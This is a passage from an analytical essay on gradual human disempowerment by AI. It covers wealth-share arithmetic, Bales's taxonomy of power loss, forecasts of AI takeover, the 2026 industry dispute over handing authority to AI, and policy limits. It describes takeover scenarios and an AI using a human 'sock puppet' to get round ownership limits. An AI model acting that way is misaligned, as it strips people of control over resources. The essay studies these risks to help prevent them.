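In the 52-year case, people's own wealth still grows by 5 per cent a year, so by the time AI systems control half of everything, people have about 12.6 times as much as they started with. Their influence over the total has halved, though their living standards may have risen greatly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen and call it relative disempowerment. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. If that competition raised rents 20 times, a family with 12.6 times its original wealth could afford less housing than before.

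In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales explains why one side can gain power without the other losing it. He distinguishes the power to do things from power over someone. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and so can do more, but her patients gain power too, because they are healthy enough to live as they like. Power over people, at least when it is illegitimate, does come at others' expense, because one party can't dominate without controlling another. Most arguments that AI systems will seek power are about the power to do things, so they need a further step to show that people would lose theirs.

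Bales separates three kinds of loss. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people can no longer build decent lives. In disenfranchisement, people lose their say over the direction of civilisation. One kind of loss can occur without another. For example, if people ran Earth pleasantly while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, people would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

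He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI systems with very ambitious goals. A system that must make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or scale, always has a use for more resources, while one that has to judge a single share trade in the next minute needs few.

Even an ambitious system might prefer trade to force, because war is costly and people could retaliate with the help of other AI systems. If it wanted to dominate people for their labour, it would have to be strong enough to overpower them but weak enough to need their work or fear their resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure that it exists. A system much stronger than this might still take resources that people need. He considers the existing arguments for such extreme capabilities and goals speculative and the question unsettled.

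Bales's argument only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, because he is writing about AI systems that seize power. He sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together have the same effect, although he notes that swarms of locusts can strip a region bare. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about this kind of accumulation. His analysis gives good reason to doubt that the process would end in extinction or destitution, but much weaker reason to doubt that people could lose their say over what society spends its resources on.

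### Taking authority back

The last row of the table is the most hopeful. People can continue to delegate heavily without ever handing over half of their wealth, as long as they keep taking some of it back.

Companies have shown that they can stop AI work when they want to. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* reports that in September 2026 the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, which hurt its competitive position. During a security push after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also halted a quarter of its production engineering projects, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The engineers instead used AI models to secure the company's systems.

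These pauses are evidence for the argument, but they were easier than what it requires. OpenAI stopped its own projects for a limited time, and its staff still knew how to run the company. A ministry that had used AI to allocate grants for fifteen years might have nobody left who could do it, which is part of RAND's worry about recovering control. Taking back 3 per cent a year would also mean choosing each year to do some things more slowly or expensively than a competitor. People are more likely to do this after a visible failure than when things seem to be going well.

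### Forecasts, old and new

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debate. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder and people in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events, and the other two were specialists.

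Participants estimated when, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power relative to humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

The gap is surprising because the groups agreed about the technology. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant an 88 per cent chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. So the sceptics expected people to stay in charge for centuries after AI had overtaken them at most mental work. Some thought that physical abilities would matter too and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. As a group, they also assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Better AI models alone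 will not settle this disagreement, which resembles the one between Cowen and Mowshowitz.

The dates should carry little weight now. They are medians of two groups of 11, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, and the participants answered before companies had agents that could do a day's work. The question was also vague, and the researchers later agreed with a critic that it was "highly imperfect", because it would count a world in which people chose to defer to AI advisers that served them well. They had found "AI takeover" difficult to define, and thought the important thing to pin down was "AI control of resources and power". Measuring the share s involves the same difficulty of deciding what counts as control.

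Newer judgements are more alarming but harder to compare. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, the researcher Andrew Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that led to extinction. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*.

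Christiano is mainly worried about AI systems that improve AI so quickly that nobody can keep up, which is a faster route to loss of control than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. OpenAI had predicted that AI could be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months, and Christiano's own estimate ranged from several months to several years. His views and Critch's show that some well-informed people think society has years rather than decades to prepare. Neither of them answered the 2023 question, so one can't infer from their views how far its median dates would have moved.

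### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, the companies building AI began arguing publicly about whether people should hand decisions to it. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that if the evidence shows the software is safer, insisting on a human driver causes deaths.

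Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, although he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. His remark closest to resource allocation is in a 2024 essay, where he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement he suggested could derive from human values.

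The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that rivals had already started to object. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that curing cancer in return for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch".

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mowshowitz's later post *Being Against Handoverism* reproduces most of his reply. Amodei argued that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished this from letting AI finish particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. His view of those was mixed, and he favoured limits where automation would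 cost too many jobs too quickly or let AI build its successors without meaningful human supervision. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

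Some critics didn't believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that such support is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people working on AI safety favour a handover. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record but objects that no company has a workable alternative. He thinks any plan other than not building superintelligence would either lead to a handover or be at least as bad.

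The companies' commercial interests affect how much weight to give all of this. Anthropic had sold shares to the public a week earlier, and OpenAI and Meta compete with it. The evidence about the companies' conduct also doesn't match either side's slogans. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic wrote that Claude made over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September, while OpenAI's researchers were running several agents at a time.

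Amodei's distinction is sound, but it protects less than it seems to, because a society could ban government by AI and still delegate most of its resource allocation to AI, one task at a time. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to separate whether machines should govern from how much work they should do alone. In resource allocation, the two questions often coincide. Setting the traffic threshold in a bill on level crossings is a drafting task, and ranking a laboratory's experiments is a scheduling task, yet both determine who receives resources.

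### Limits for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own or trade, and required human oversight of critical decisions. They also hope for social norms against AI that is too autonomous. The wealth arithmetic shows roughly what each limit would have to achieve.

If AI-controlled wealth grows by 20 per cent a year and other wealth by 5 per cent, a tax on AI's gains would have to take three quarters of them to stop AI's share from rising. A 50 per cent tax would cut growth to 10 per cent and delay parity from 52 years to about 148, or longer if the revenue went to people. Deciding what to tax is difficult, because it is hard to tell how much of a firm's revenue comes from AI when it has ten employees and a thousand agents. Mowshowitz expects that almost all income eventually would. Even so, a tax could fall on profits or compute, which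 are easier to measure, and he thinks governments should try. Because the money would pass through the state, a tax would also make the outcome depend more on politics.

Limits on ownership are weaker than they look. A company that follows software's instructions can own property, and Mowshowitz points out that an AI system could find a person willing to act as its "sock puppet". More importantly, ownership limits don't restrict delegation. In the 34-year case, AI systems own nothing but still end up controlling half of everyone's money.

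Requiring a minimum level of human participation addresses delegation directly. Moon and Boudreaux propose a version of this rule that sets a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions. But the rule achieves nothing if people approve everything, and Mowshowitz questions the value of oversight when overseers know they can't judge better than the system and may lose their jobs for slowing it down. The rule would work best where decisions are few and important, people have time to think, and someone tests them with planted errors. A national budget fits these conditions better than a million small loans do.

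All of these limits cost something, which creates pressure to avoid them. Suppose two insurers each make a profit of 8 per cent of revenue and spend 5 per cent of revenue on human review of claims. If one drops the review, it can cut its prices by 4 per cent and still earn more than before. If the law requires both to keep reviewers, neither gains this advantage, but a foreign insurer might. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could be the ones whose people have the least influence, and they expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

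The competitive pressure is uneven, though. Voters can't move a referendum on a tram line abroad, and foreign rivals can't undercut a parliament's budget debate, so a country acting alone could most easily keep people in charge of public spending, land use and courts. This would be hardest in exports, finance and especially defence, where the country may lose to others that don't keep people in charge.

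Governments and companies would need an agreement for those. OpenAI proposes shared standards that limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and require developers to prove they have safeguards before passing each new threshold. Altman has said that preventing a gradual handover means dealing with competitive pressure and with both accidental and deliberate transfers of control.

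Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Ball called for an end to the AI "race" and for international coordination. That week Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly with its rivals. President Trump dismissed worries about existential risk and said his priority was to keep America's lead over China. Mowshowitz thinks controlling how people use AI would be much harder than pausing its development. A pause needs agreement among a few companies and governments, while a limit on delegation to AI has to bind every firm, ministry and saver who would gain by ignoring it.
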